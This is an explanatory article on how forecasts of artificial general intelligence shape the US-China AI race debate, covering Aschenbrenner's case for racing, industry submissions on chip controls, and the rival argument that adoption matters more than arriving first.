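# AI Timeline Forecasts in the US-China Race Debate, and Whether They Change What Governments Do

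## What is being forecast, and how a date becomes an argument about China

AI timeline forecasts are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of general ability, usually the ability to do nearly any intellectual work a person can. In the United States, these estimates have become part of an argument about foreign policy. Some officials, company heads and researchers argue that if such a system is only a few years away, the United States must build it before China does. Some critics of that view think the spread of AI through economies and armies matters more than who builds the most capable system first. Other critics accept that the date may be near and take it as a reason to slow down.

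### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. One example would be a single system that could draft a contract, audit a company's accounts and plan a chemistry experiment, each as well as a competent professional. Definitions vary, and a stricter one leads to a later forecast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require AGI to match the most competent humans, and note that a few writers believe AGI is already here.

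Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. Since September 2026 the word has had a second, political meaning. President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US government documents would rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence", as Al Jazeera reported in *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The White House used the new name when it announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Berkowitz (2026) covered in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, kept the old name in its report on the same talks, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). A government document that mentions "super intelligence" may therefore be about ordinary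 AI, such as a chatbot.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a similar threshold will arrive, and people in the field call it short if it falls within about five years. Many leaders of the top AI companies hold short timelines. They expect models to keep improving predictably as developers add data, computing power and size. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that if this pattern lasts, superintelligence could come in three to five years. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, respondents put even odds on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. The two forecasts differ partly because people disagree and partly because they were estimating different things, since the thresholds differ and the shorter forecast depends on a trend continuing. Expected dates have also moved considerably earlier since 2023.

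Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The case for a fast takeoff is that an AI system that can do AI research helps to build its successor, which does the research better, and so on. The gains may also extend to chip design and manufacture. In the extreme case, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, an AI system might match its laboratory's engineers in January and far surpass them by December. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement, production and everyday practice, so takeoff could last decades, which would give other countries time to catch up.

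Such a catch-up would matter less if the leader had already gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals lastingly. The usual example is a country whose AI could find and destroy every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, eliminating its rival's nuclear deterrent. Whether any AI could do this is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

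Compute is the computing power, mainly from advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI. American firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent, according to an article in Foreign Affairs. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or remote computing to another country. For instance, the US government has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China only under certain conditions.

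### A race before there was a date

American talk of an AI race with China began several years before anyone in government worried much about AGI. It is usually dated to July 20, 2017, when China's State Council issued a national AI strategy. DigiChina's English translation, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017), calls AI a new focus of international competition and sets out to build a "first-mover advantage" for China. Under the plan, China would keep pace with the world's advanced level by 2020, with a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan; lead in some technologies by 2025, with an industry worth more than 400 billion; and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth more than a trillion.

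The 2030 date in the plan was a target for research standing and industrial output, not a prediction that machines would match people by then. The plan also openly listed Chinese weaknesses, including basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and a shortage of top researchers. These drew less attention abroad than the plan's ambition did. DigiChina's translators later wrote that "governments and markets worldwide took notice."

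American companies soon cited the rivalry to oppose regulation, an argument that didn't need a forecast of AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* lists the same argument among the main ones that opponents made against a federal data protection law and, in 2022, against a package of antitrust bills.

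The *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which did most to give the race official standing, did not either. Congress had created the commission, whose fifteen technologists, executives, academics and security professionals were led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work. In the 2021 report, the commissioners warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. They held that advances in AI build on themselves and favour whoever moves first. Schmidt and Work wrote in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, "We must win the AI competition."

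The commissioners saw China as a rival, believed there was an advantage in moving first, and gave a ten-year timeline, but the timeline was for when China might overtake the United States. They were cautious about the technology itself. They denied that the contest resembled the space race to the moon, and NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* described existing systems as narrow, lacking in common sense and hard to forecast. Their urgency came from an idea Schmidt and Work borrowed from Henry Kissinger, that governments have the most freedom to act when they know the least and have often lost it by the time they know more.

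The date entered the argument later. Transformer reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, three ideas spread together through Washington's policy circles: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would hold a lasting advantage. Transformer's article is a polemic against industry lobbying, and its publisher discloses that its main funder is one of the foundations the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's thinking. But the commission's own text supports this order of events, since it shows that prominent Americans were arguing for a race in 2021 without any date for AGI.

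### The argument step by step

With a date added, the case for racing runs as follows.

1. AGI will arrive within N years, where N is small.
2. Whoever arrives first gains a lasting advantage over everyone else.
3. China is close behind and is trying to get there.
4. Government action can change the order of arrival.
5. Therefore the US government should speed up AI development at home and slow it down in China.

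Advocates rarely state the whole argument this plainly, but they do state its parts. Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, stated premise 2 almost word for word in 2024 when he said that the United States would face a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first (The Washington Times, 2024). That year his commission recommended that the government fund a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. This is the first half of the argument's conclusion. The second half, chip controls, relies on the American lead in compute. If training the best models takes vast numbers of chips that American firms design, Washington can withhold those chips.

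The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold. If AGI is three years away but rivals can copy it within months, coming second does little harm, and a near date gives no special reason to hurry. If the advantage would last but China is not trying for it, the United States could take its time. The argument also rests on an assumption missing from the list, that the country that wins the race will be able to control what it has built.

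People who want to race accept every step of the argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known cases for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He also addressed the missing assumption, arguing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because a country well ahead could use part of its lead for safety work.

Those who put adoption first usually reject the argument's first premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who served as the White House's AI czar, still described a contest with China, but he defined winning as having the world run on American technology rather than Chinese. This definition replaces premise 2, because no single moment of arrival decides the outcome. The conclusion that the government should speed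 up at home still follows, but withholding chips from foreign buyers now looks like giving away customers.

Advocates of restraint often accept the near date but treat it as a reason not to race. Rendall and colleagues argue that a nearer AGI leaves less time to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, and that a race would shorten that time further. On premise 2, they argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence might itself hold the decisive advantage, and both governments would then lose. On premise 3, they doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence but say it might start if it came to believe that the United States was. Government action can therefore start a race as well as change who gets there first.

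Some of the people who made the policy now treat these premises as open. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, separates three disagreements that bear on premises 1 to 3: whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for slower, uneven gains; whether rivals can quickly imitate a breakthrough; and whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on adoption. Even a correct forecast of a short timeline would settle at most part of the first disagreement and neither of the others.

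### Why the date matters

A measure that needs L years to show results can affect who reaches AGI first only if L is smaller than N. The commissioners of 2021 were thinking in terms of a decade, so they could recommend many measures at once: coordinated controls on chipmaking equipment, a new National Defense Education Act running from primary school to graduate fellowships, easier immigration for skilled workers, work on international technical standards, and domestic chip plants.

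If N is three, most of the policies on that list would take effect too late. Students who enter university this year would graduate after the race is over, and children now in primary school would be too young to affect it. A treaty limiting AI development could also take too long, because negotiators would have to agree on terms and on inspections both sides could accept. An export ban can stop shipments within weeks. Building a data centre is slower, but a government can help a company open one within a couple of years by waiving permits and finding electricity. This is why people who expect a near date tend to favour denying China chips and building quickly.

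The date also changes how people weigh the drawbacks of chip controls. The controls help early, by leaving Chinese laboratories with less compute than they would otherwise have. Their main drawback comes later, because Chinese firms that cannot buy American chips have more reason to make their own. This is why Sacks preferred to keep Chinese AI running on American hardware. Someone who expects a decisive contest in three years can nearly ignore that drawback, since it would come after the contest was decided, but it matters to someone who expects a commercial and military rivalry lasting twenty years. Transformer argues that if AGI is not the finish line, the case for choking China's chip supply "starts to unravel".

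A government may want to keep advanced chips from a rival's army whatever it thinks about AGI, so some case for chip denial remains regardless of the forecast. But a forecast date can be too near even for chip denial to help, because a ban on new sales does not affect chips already running in Chinese data centres.

A near date favours quick measures, which can be cooperative as well as hostile. Leaders can agree on an emergency channel in one meeting, while a new chip plant takes years to build, though it appeals to hawks. Whether a government should move quickly to deny chips or to open talks depends on the argument's other premises.

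### Chronology

- **July 2017:** China's State Council issues its plan to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- **2021:** The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence publishes its final report.
- **October 2022:** The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.
- **June 2024:** Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
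- **October 2024:** Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he proposes that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI first.
- **January 2025:** Donald Trump returns to the presidency and revokes Biden's executive order on AI.
- **May 2026:** Trump meets Xi Jinping in Beijing, in what CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) describes as probably the first of four meetings that year.
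- **September 2026:** Xi visits Washington, where the two governments agree to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

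## The case for reaching AGI before China

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* is still the fullest case for racing. It predicts AGI around 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. Building on that forecast chapter by chapter, it argues that superintelligence would give whoever has it a crushing military lead, that China will try to get it, and that the US government will have to take charge of getting there first.

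### From a trend line to a government project

The opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, extrapolates from past growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with better algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Aschenbrenner measures this growth in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency had each been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. Effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, which he compares to a preschooler, and GPT-4 in 2023, which he compares to a smart high-school student. He expected another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of 5, or a factor of 100,000. He also expected large gains from "unhobbling", his term for giving models memory, the use of a computer and time to think before they answer. He reasoned that a second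 jump as big as the first could well produce a system able to do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he means by AGI.

People can estimate the growth in effective compute, but the step from there to "as able as a researcher" rests on the comparison with schoolchildren, which Aschenbrenner himself calls flawed. He also warned that his error bars were large, mainly because developers were running out of internet text to train on. Later evidence has mostly supported him. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by January 2026 AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own models. Programming is only part of a researcher's job, though, and someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

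In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner argues that AGI would lead to an intelligence explosion. He estimates that the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred a leading laboratory employed when he wrote. These automated researchers would have to share a limited stock of chips for their experiments, so a million times more effort wouldn't bring a million times more progress. He settles on a tenfold speed-up, which would produce a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. That is a gain of at least 5 orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

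The tenfold figure is Aschenbrenner's judgement, which he supports by observing that some human researchers already get ten times as much as others from the same computing power. He accepts that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, and says this might delay superintelligence by a couple of years, though not beyond the end of the decade. He thinks the strongest objection is from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why, if extra researchers are so valuable, tens of thousands of academic researchers add so little to the leading laboratories' progress.

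In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the military value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner supposes that superintelligent researchers could fit a century of military technology into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would equal the coalition's lead over Iraq. If takeoff is very fast, he thinks a few months might be enough. The comparison assumes that a country can build new weapons nearly as fast as its AI can design them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to make that possible, though he grants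 that many frictions could slow progress.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner forecast that Beijing would "wake up" to AGI as capabilities and revenues rose. He did not claim that China was already racing. He rated the best Chinese models as no better than those of second-tier American laboratories, and wrote that he did not know the Communist Party's intentions. But he thought China could catch up in two ways. It could outbuild the United States, since its factories could already make chips comparable to Nvidia's older A100 and it had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. It could also steal American algorithms, which he thought might soon be worth as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold advantage in computing power. He thought the laboratories guarded them so poorly that Chinese spies could take the methods or the finished model.

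So far China has had more trouble outbuilding the United States than Aschenbrenner expected. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese models are nonetheless close to American ones because of talent, smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If this is right, China relies largely on American technology to reach the frontier, and Washington has more power to stop it than he supposed.

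The last step in the argument is a government AGI project, which Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project* would exist in some form by 2027 or 2028. He described this as a forecast of what frightened officials would do, comparing it to the sudden shutdowns of March 2020. But he also endorsed the project, calling it "the only sane one" of the available options and arguing that it would be better to start early than late. He thought the laboratories might work for the Pentagon as Boeing does, or merge into a joint venture, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. He didn't expect outright nationalisation. His main reason for supporting a government project was that no private company could keep out Chinese intelligence. He also thought it reckless to let a chief executive command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal.

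### Amodei's coalition

Dario Amodei's version relies more on alliances. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI, could come as early as 2026, according to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*. He proposed an "entente strategy", a name that Transformer traces to a draft from the research organisation RAND. A group of democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to key chips. The coalition's stick would be "robust military superiority", a phrase of Amodei's quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. Its carrot would be a share of the benefits of powerful AI, offered to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy.

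Aschenbrenner would also offer China a deal once the United States was clearly winning. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted limits on the technology. Beijing would presumably find this easier to accept than Amodei's bargain, since it leaves the Communist Party in power.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Amodei argued that export controls on chips could decide whether the world had one leading AI power or two. Transformer quotes his warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first.

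In March 2025 his company responded to the White House's request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) said that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and would be built during Trump's term. It meant a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, works alone for days or weeks, and can operate laboratory equipment through a computer, which is a higher bar than Aschenbrenner's. In a public summary of the submission, Anthropic said it expected such systems in "late 2026 or early 2027". A government reader could therefore have taken these dates as either the earliest plausible ones or the likely ones. By May 2026 the company was writing that it expected transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, a looser forecast.

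### Three uses of a deadline

Advocates have cited the race to argue for denying chips to China, building faster at home, and loosening the rules for AI companies.

Anthropic made the most detailed case for denying chips to China. In its submission, it asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had introduced in 2024 for sale to China. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's H100 for initial training but excels at generating text, which newer training methods need in large quantities. Anthropic also wanted the government to sign anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries that host more than 50,000 American chips, and to lower the limit, then about $40 million, on orders that many countries could place without review. Aschenbrenner also praised chip controls, but he thought China could make enough chips of its own, so he put more weight on securing the laboratories before they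 leaked key breakthroughs in the following 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic and Aschenbrenner also used their dates to argue for building more power infrastructure. Anthropic projected that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and proposed that the country add 50 gigawatts for AI by that year. Aschenbrenner expected the largest future cluster to need 100 gigawatts, and complained that American power projects get stuck in permitting for a decade. This request follows closely from the forecast, because a power line that opens in 2035 would be too late for a contest in 2027.

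The request for lighter rules came from OpenAI. Fortune (2025) noted that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for AI regulation many times, but the company now wanted protection from state AI laws. OpenAI (2025) responded to the White House a week after Anthropic and counted 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year. It argued that such laws give China an advantage because they are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. It made a similar argument about copyright. If Chinese developers could train on any data and American companies lost the protection of fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying, then "the race for AI is effectively over." The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #11*, thought the legal position was defensible but objected to the rhetoric, which all but declared that authoritarians would conquer America without fair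 use.

OpenAI invoked China to support all five groups of proposals in its submission, including those on exports, infrastructure and government use of AI. It gave no date for AGI, writing only that American companies were approaching it. The deadline in the submission is 2030, the target year in China's 2017 plan.

| | Date given | Deny chips to China | Build faster | Lighter rules for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
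| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AGI by about 2027 | Yes, with more stress on guarding secrets | Yes | No; expects a government project |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | Yes, and tighter than before | Yes, 50 gigawatts by 2027 | No; faster permits for energy and data centres |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None for AGI | Yes, with easier terms for friendly countries | Yes | Yes, on state laws and copyright |

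Anthropic asked for more government involvement in AI itself, including federal testing of models. It said developers should have to test for critical security risks if evidence of such risks appeared. Aschenbrenner doubted that ordinary regulation could keep up with an intelligence explosion and wanted something closer to a military chain of command. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both gave a date and wanted more government involvement, while the company that wanted more freedom gave no date. Three documents are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because a company that says it is two years from building AI equivalent to a country's worth of geniuses would have trouble justifying a request to be left alone.

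Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI, made a more public appeal that relied less on forecasts. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement linked to a letter with a five-point plan, which Transformer describes as based on China's surging capabilities and the danger of falling behind. Wang had earlier told a House subcommittee that whichever country integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest and best will win. That argument is about military adoption and would hold even if AGI never came. Within weeks of the letter, he joined Eric Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, in arguing against a government AGI project modeled on the Manhattan Project, as reported in Fortune's *The problem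 with a Manhattan Project for AGI* (2025).

### Why a democracy should hold the lead

Aschenbrenner argues that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate, and that it must be the United States. The second claim follows from the first only with a moral premise, because without one a strategist in Beijing could make the same argument for China.

Aschenbrenner argues that past dictatorships all fell eventually, but one with advanced AI might not. A dictator depends on soldiers and police, who may refuse an order or join a revolt. Robots that obey perfectly would remove that danger, and AI could also watch every citizen for signs of dissent. Anthropic also wrote in its 2026 paper that the need for human enforcers has historically limited authoritarian rule. Aschenbrenner adds that his argument doesn't depend on American values being better. He says he doesn't know what the right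 values are, so he wants power to stay with political systems that can notice and correct their mistakes.

Former senator Kyrsten Sinema put the case more bluntly. Quoted in AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, she warned that China would "program the AI with Chinese values" and said she wanted American values to be the world's. This is a weaker reason to race, because the values people learn from AI products depend on whose products they choose, and a country could reach AGI first without making the products most people use.

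The harder problem for the premise is that a democracy with such power might not stay democratic. Aschenbrenner concedes that anyone would struggle to resist the temptation to abuse it. He trusts courts, the Constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders to prevent that. But an army of obedient robots, American or Chinese, would have no such officers. Amodei's central demand in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), as The Decoder summarises it, was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The leading country would have to enforce that limit on itself.

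### Why not slow down together?

People who fear superintelligence often propose that the United States and China agree to slow down. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" and contrasts it with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s Washington and Moscow could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by cheating and building a few hundred more. An agreement to stop just short of superintelligence would lack that margin of safety. If a few months' lead is decisive, both sides would know that one secret project could win everything.

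Aschenbrenner's alternative is to get ahead first and use part of the lead for safety. The United States can pause to make sure it can control its next system, and still stay ahead, only if the pause is shorter than its lead. With a 24-month lead, a six-month pause would leave it 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, the same pause would put China four months ahead, so in practice no president would order it. This is why he treats the size of the lead as a safety measure in its own right.

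Anthropic's 2026 paper follows similar reasoning. The company argued that in a neck-and-neck race, laboratories would release models without careful testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but thought they were most likely to succeed if the United States was far ahead, and it aimed for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It wrote that American models were estimated to be at least several months ahead. If the lead was near that minimum, a six-month pause might have used up all of it. In that case, the reply amounts to a promise to be cautious later, once tighter controls have widened the lead.

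Aschenbrenner admits that if China were about to fall permanently behind, it would have a strong incentive to attack American data centres while it still could. He hopes that his offer of non-interference would prevent this. Using the lead to pause would also require American laboratories to coordinate, because they compete with one another and a company that paused alone would mostly be giving its place to a rival. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this, and it is one of his arguments for putting the government in charge.

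### Who profits from the argument

Many of the people who make this case stand to gain from it. Aschenbrenner runs an investment firm focused on AGI, as he discloses in his note for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). Wang's company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Anthropic has a $200 million Pentagon contract, and The Decoder reports that critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition. Transformer recounts that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up, but one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

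At the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Froman asked Amodei whether Anthropic's talk of its mission was all marketing. Amodei began his answer with why he and his colleagues had left OpenAI. The advocates' policy requests are a better defence than anyone's account of their motives. Anthropic asked the government to test its models and to press AI companies to disclose more about their security. Aschenbrenner wants to take final control of superintelligence away from the companies altogether. Nvidia, which calls export controls "misguided", also has a financial interest, because it sells the chips.

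This defence doesn't cover everything on the list. Chip controls also hold back Chinese companies whose cheaper models compete with Anthropic's. The objection is strongest where a near date doesn't explain the request. Someone who sincerely expects powerful AI by 2027 has reason to want power stations by then, but favourable copyright rules would benefit OpenAI just as much if AGI were thirty years away.

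## The case that adoption matters more than arriving first

People who put adoption first mostly want policies that would make sense whether AGI is three years away or thirty. Some were officials in the second Trump administration, who argued that the United States wins if the world buys American AI. Others are scholars, who argue that a country gains power from a technology by using it widely at home, whoever invented it. The two groups differ when an American company runs its business on a Chinese model, which the officials would see as a defeat and the scholars might see as a gain.

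### Winning as market share

Sriram Krishnan dismissed imminent AGI in a post after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The industry's mood had changed since January, when Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying the term wasn't useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*). Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *GPT-5* (2025) that the botched release could give Washington a false impression that progress had stalled. In *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*, he quoted a commentator who thought Krishnan had read too much into a product name. OpenAI had named a cheap, fast model GPT-5, while another of its models had just won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

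David Sacks's definition of winning, a world that runs on American technology, doesn't depend on Krishnan's forecast. The idea is that early customers tend to stay. If a ministry in Riyadh builds its services on Nvidia chips, its engineers will learn Nvidia's software, and switching suppliers later will be expensive. In May 2025 Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" to justify selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Someone who expects AGI soon might have used the same words to argue against the sales.

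The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 combined the goal of adoption with the idea of a race to arrive first. Transformer describes the plan's goal as global dominance through wide adoption of American technology. To achieve this, the government would remove regulations, speed up data centre construction and buy more AI itself, especially for the Pentagon. Yet Lawfare quotes a line in which the plan compares the contest to the space race, and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* reads the plan as describing a single finish line and a single victor. Competition for market share has no such end point, since a country that leads in sales one year can lose that lead the next.

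Sacks has gone back and forth between emphasizing adoption and emphasizing who arrives first. In June 2026, after leaving government, he warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, which he estimated at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A slightly better model helps to sell American technology, but so do low prices and reliable supply. If adoption decides the contest, losing a lead of a few months should hurt the United States but not defeat it.

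Krishnan left the White House at the end of that month (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). It is unclear how much of the doctrine outlasted the two men. In September, *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) described the administration as believing in getting to superintelligence first. In October, a new body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on AI risks, including losing control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). A government that saw AI only as an export would have less reason to ask for such a report.

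The people behind this doctrine, like those who want to race, have money in the industry. Transformer lists Amazon, Meta and xAI among Sacks's investments. Krishnan came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and is now raising an AI fund of about $500 million, according to The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*.

### How a technology turns into national power

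The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the main historical argument for adoption in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries pull ahead by spreading general-purpose technologies widely. These technologies, such as electricity or the computer, are useful in almost every sector but need many further inventions and new skills before they bring large benefits. Ding argues that the usual account, in which a country rises by dominating the new industries of its day, overlooks how these technologies work.

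In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, the glamorous science-based industry of the time, but the United States overtook the other industrial powers. Ding argues that it did so by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through one industry after another, which required a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan, then ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, would become the leading economic power. It didn't, and Ding's explanation is that American businesses used computers more widely, helped by universities that trained far more people in software. Someone applying his theory to AI would focus less on which laboratories are best and more on how many engineers can make AI work in a hospital or a steel mill.

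The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal", a word they also use for technologies as important as electricity, because they expect people to absorb it in stages. Researchers find a new method, companies build products with it, workers learn to use the products, and organisations then reorganise around them. The last stage is usually the slowest. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had put small motors on individual machines and rearranged the factory.

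Narayanan and Kapoor call treating AGI as a milestone "seductive but misguided", in a passage quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). They argue that AGI marks no clear threshold and that its important effects will depend on slow diffusion. On this view, most hospitals would work the same way the day after a laboratory announced AGI, and probably the following year too.

*The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (Foreign Affairs, September 2025), applies the argument to the rivalry with China. They point out that no single country or company captured the gains from electricity. Nikolaus Otto, a German, invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but companies around the world profited from cars, and Ford dominated the early market through better production rather than better engines. They want Washington to treat the contest as a marathon.

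A country can have the better model and still fall behind. To use invented numbers, suppose the best American model saves 30 percent of the labour on any task where people use it, and a slightly older Chinese model saves 25 percent. If Americans use theirs for a fifth of all tasks and the Chinese use theirs for two fifths, the United States saves 6 percent of its labour and China saves 10 percent. China could copy the better model in months, while the United States would need years to double its adoption, because companies would have to clean up their data, retrain staff and change how they work. But if the American model became more than twice as useful as the Chinese one, the United States would come out ahead even with half the adoption. The argument therefore holds only if the gap between the best models stays fairly small.

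Armed forces face the same delays. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies had learned to make better use of it. A military with an excellent AI model still has to buy equipment that can run it, connect it to its own data, and train officers to know when the model is likely to be wrong.

### What the two versions ask of government

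Horowitz and Kahn recommend less dramatic measures than a Manhattan Project. They want public employees at every level to receive training, including on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answers too much. They also want the government to modernise its computers and data, and to spend billions of dollars over a few years on buying AI, mostly for the Pentagon. They argue partly that a government that makes AI work in a large bureaucracy gives private companies an example to follow. They cite industry surveys in which 88 percent of AI pilot projects never reached production.

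People who prioritize adoption still want officials to think about AGI, and they admit that some of their proposals would bring it closer. More power plants and research funding help both a hospital that wants to use AI and a laboratory trying to build AGI. Advocates of adoption can therefore often support the same domestic budget as those who want to reach AGI first.

They are more likely to disagree about exports. Selling chips abroad directly serves Sacks's goal, and the sales that followed from his doctrine included sales to China. On Ding's theory, a sale to Saudi Arabia earns money but doesn't bring AI into American factories, and a sale to China may speed up adoption by the main rival. Someone who accepts Ding's history could reasonably oppose sales that Sacks supports.

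Sacks and the Lawfare article also disagree about regulation. Sacks treats rules as a handicap in the race. The Lawfare article accepts that American superiority in AI has some value, but argues that this doesn't justify abandoning the cost-benefit analysis that regulators apply to every other technology. It would measure leadership partly by how reliable and safe American AI is. That fits an adoption strategy well, since a hospital will be slow to buy a system it can't trust.

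### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, gave Congress an unusually detailed joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers (House Select Committee on China, 2026; House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees investigated for seven months and questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

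Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. The lawmakers found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that no American developer offered a downloadable model that matched them.

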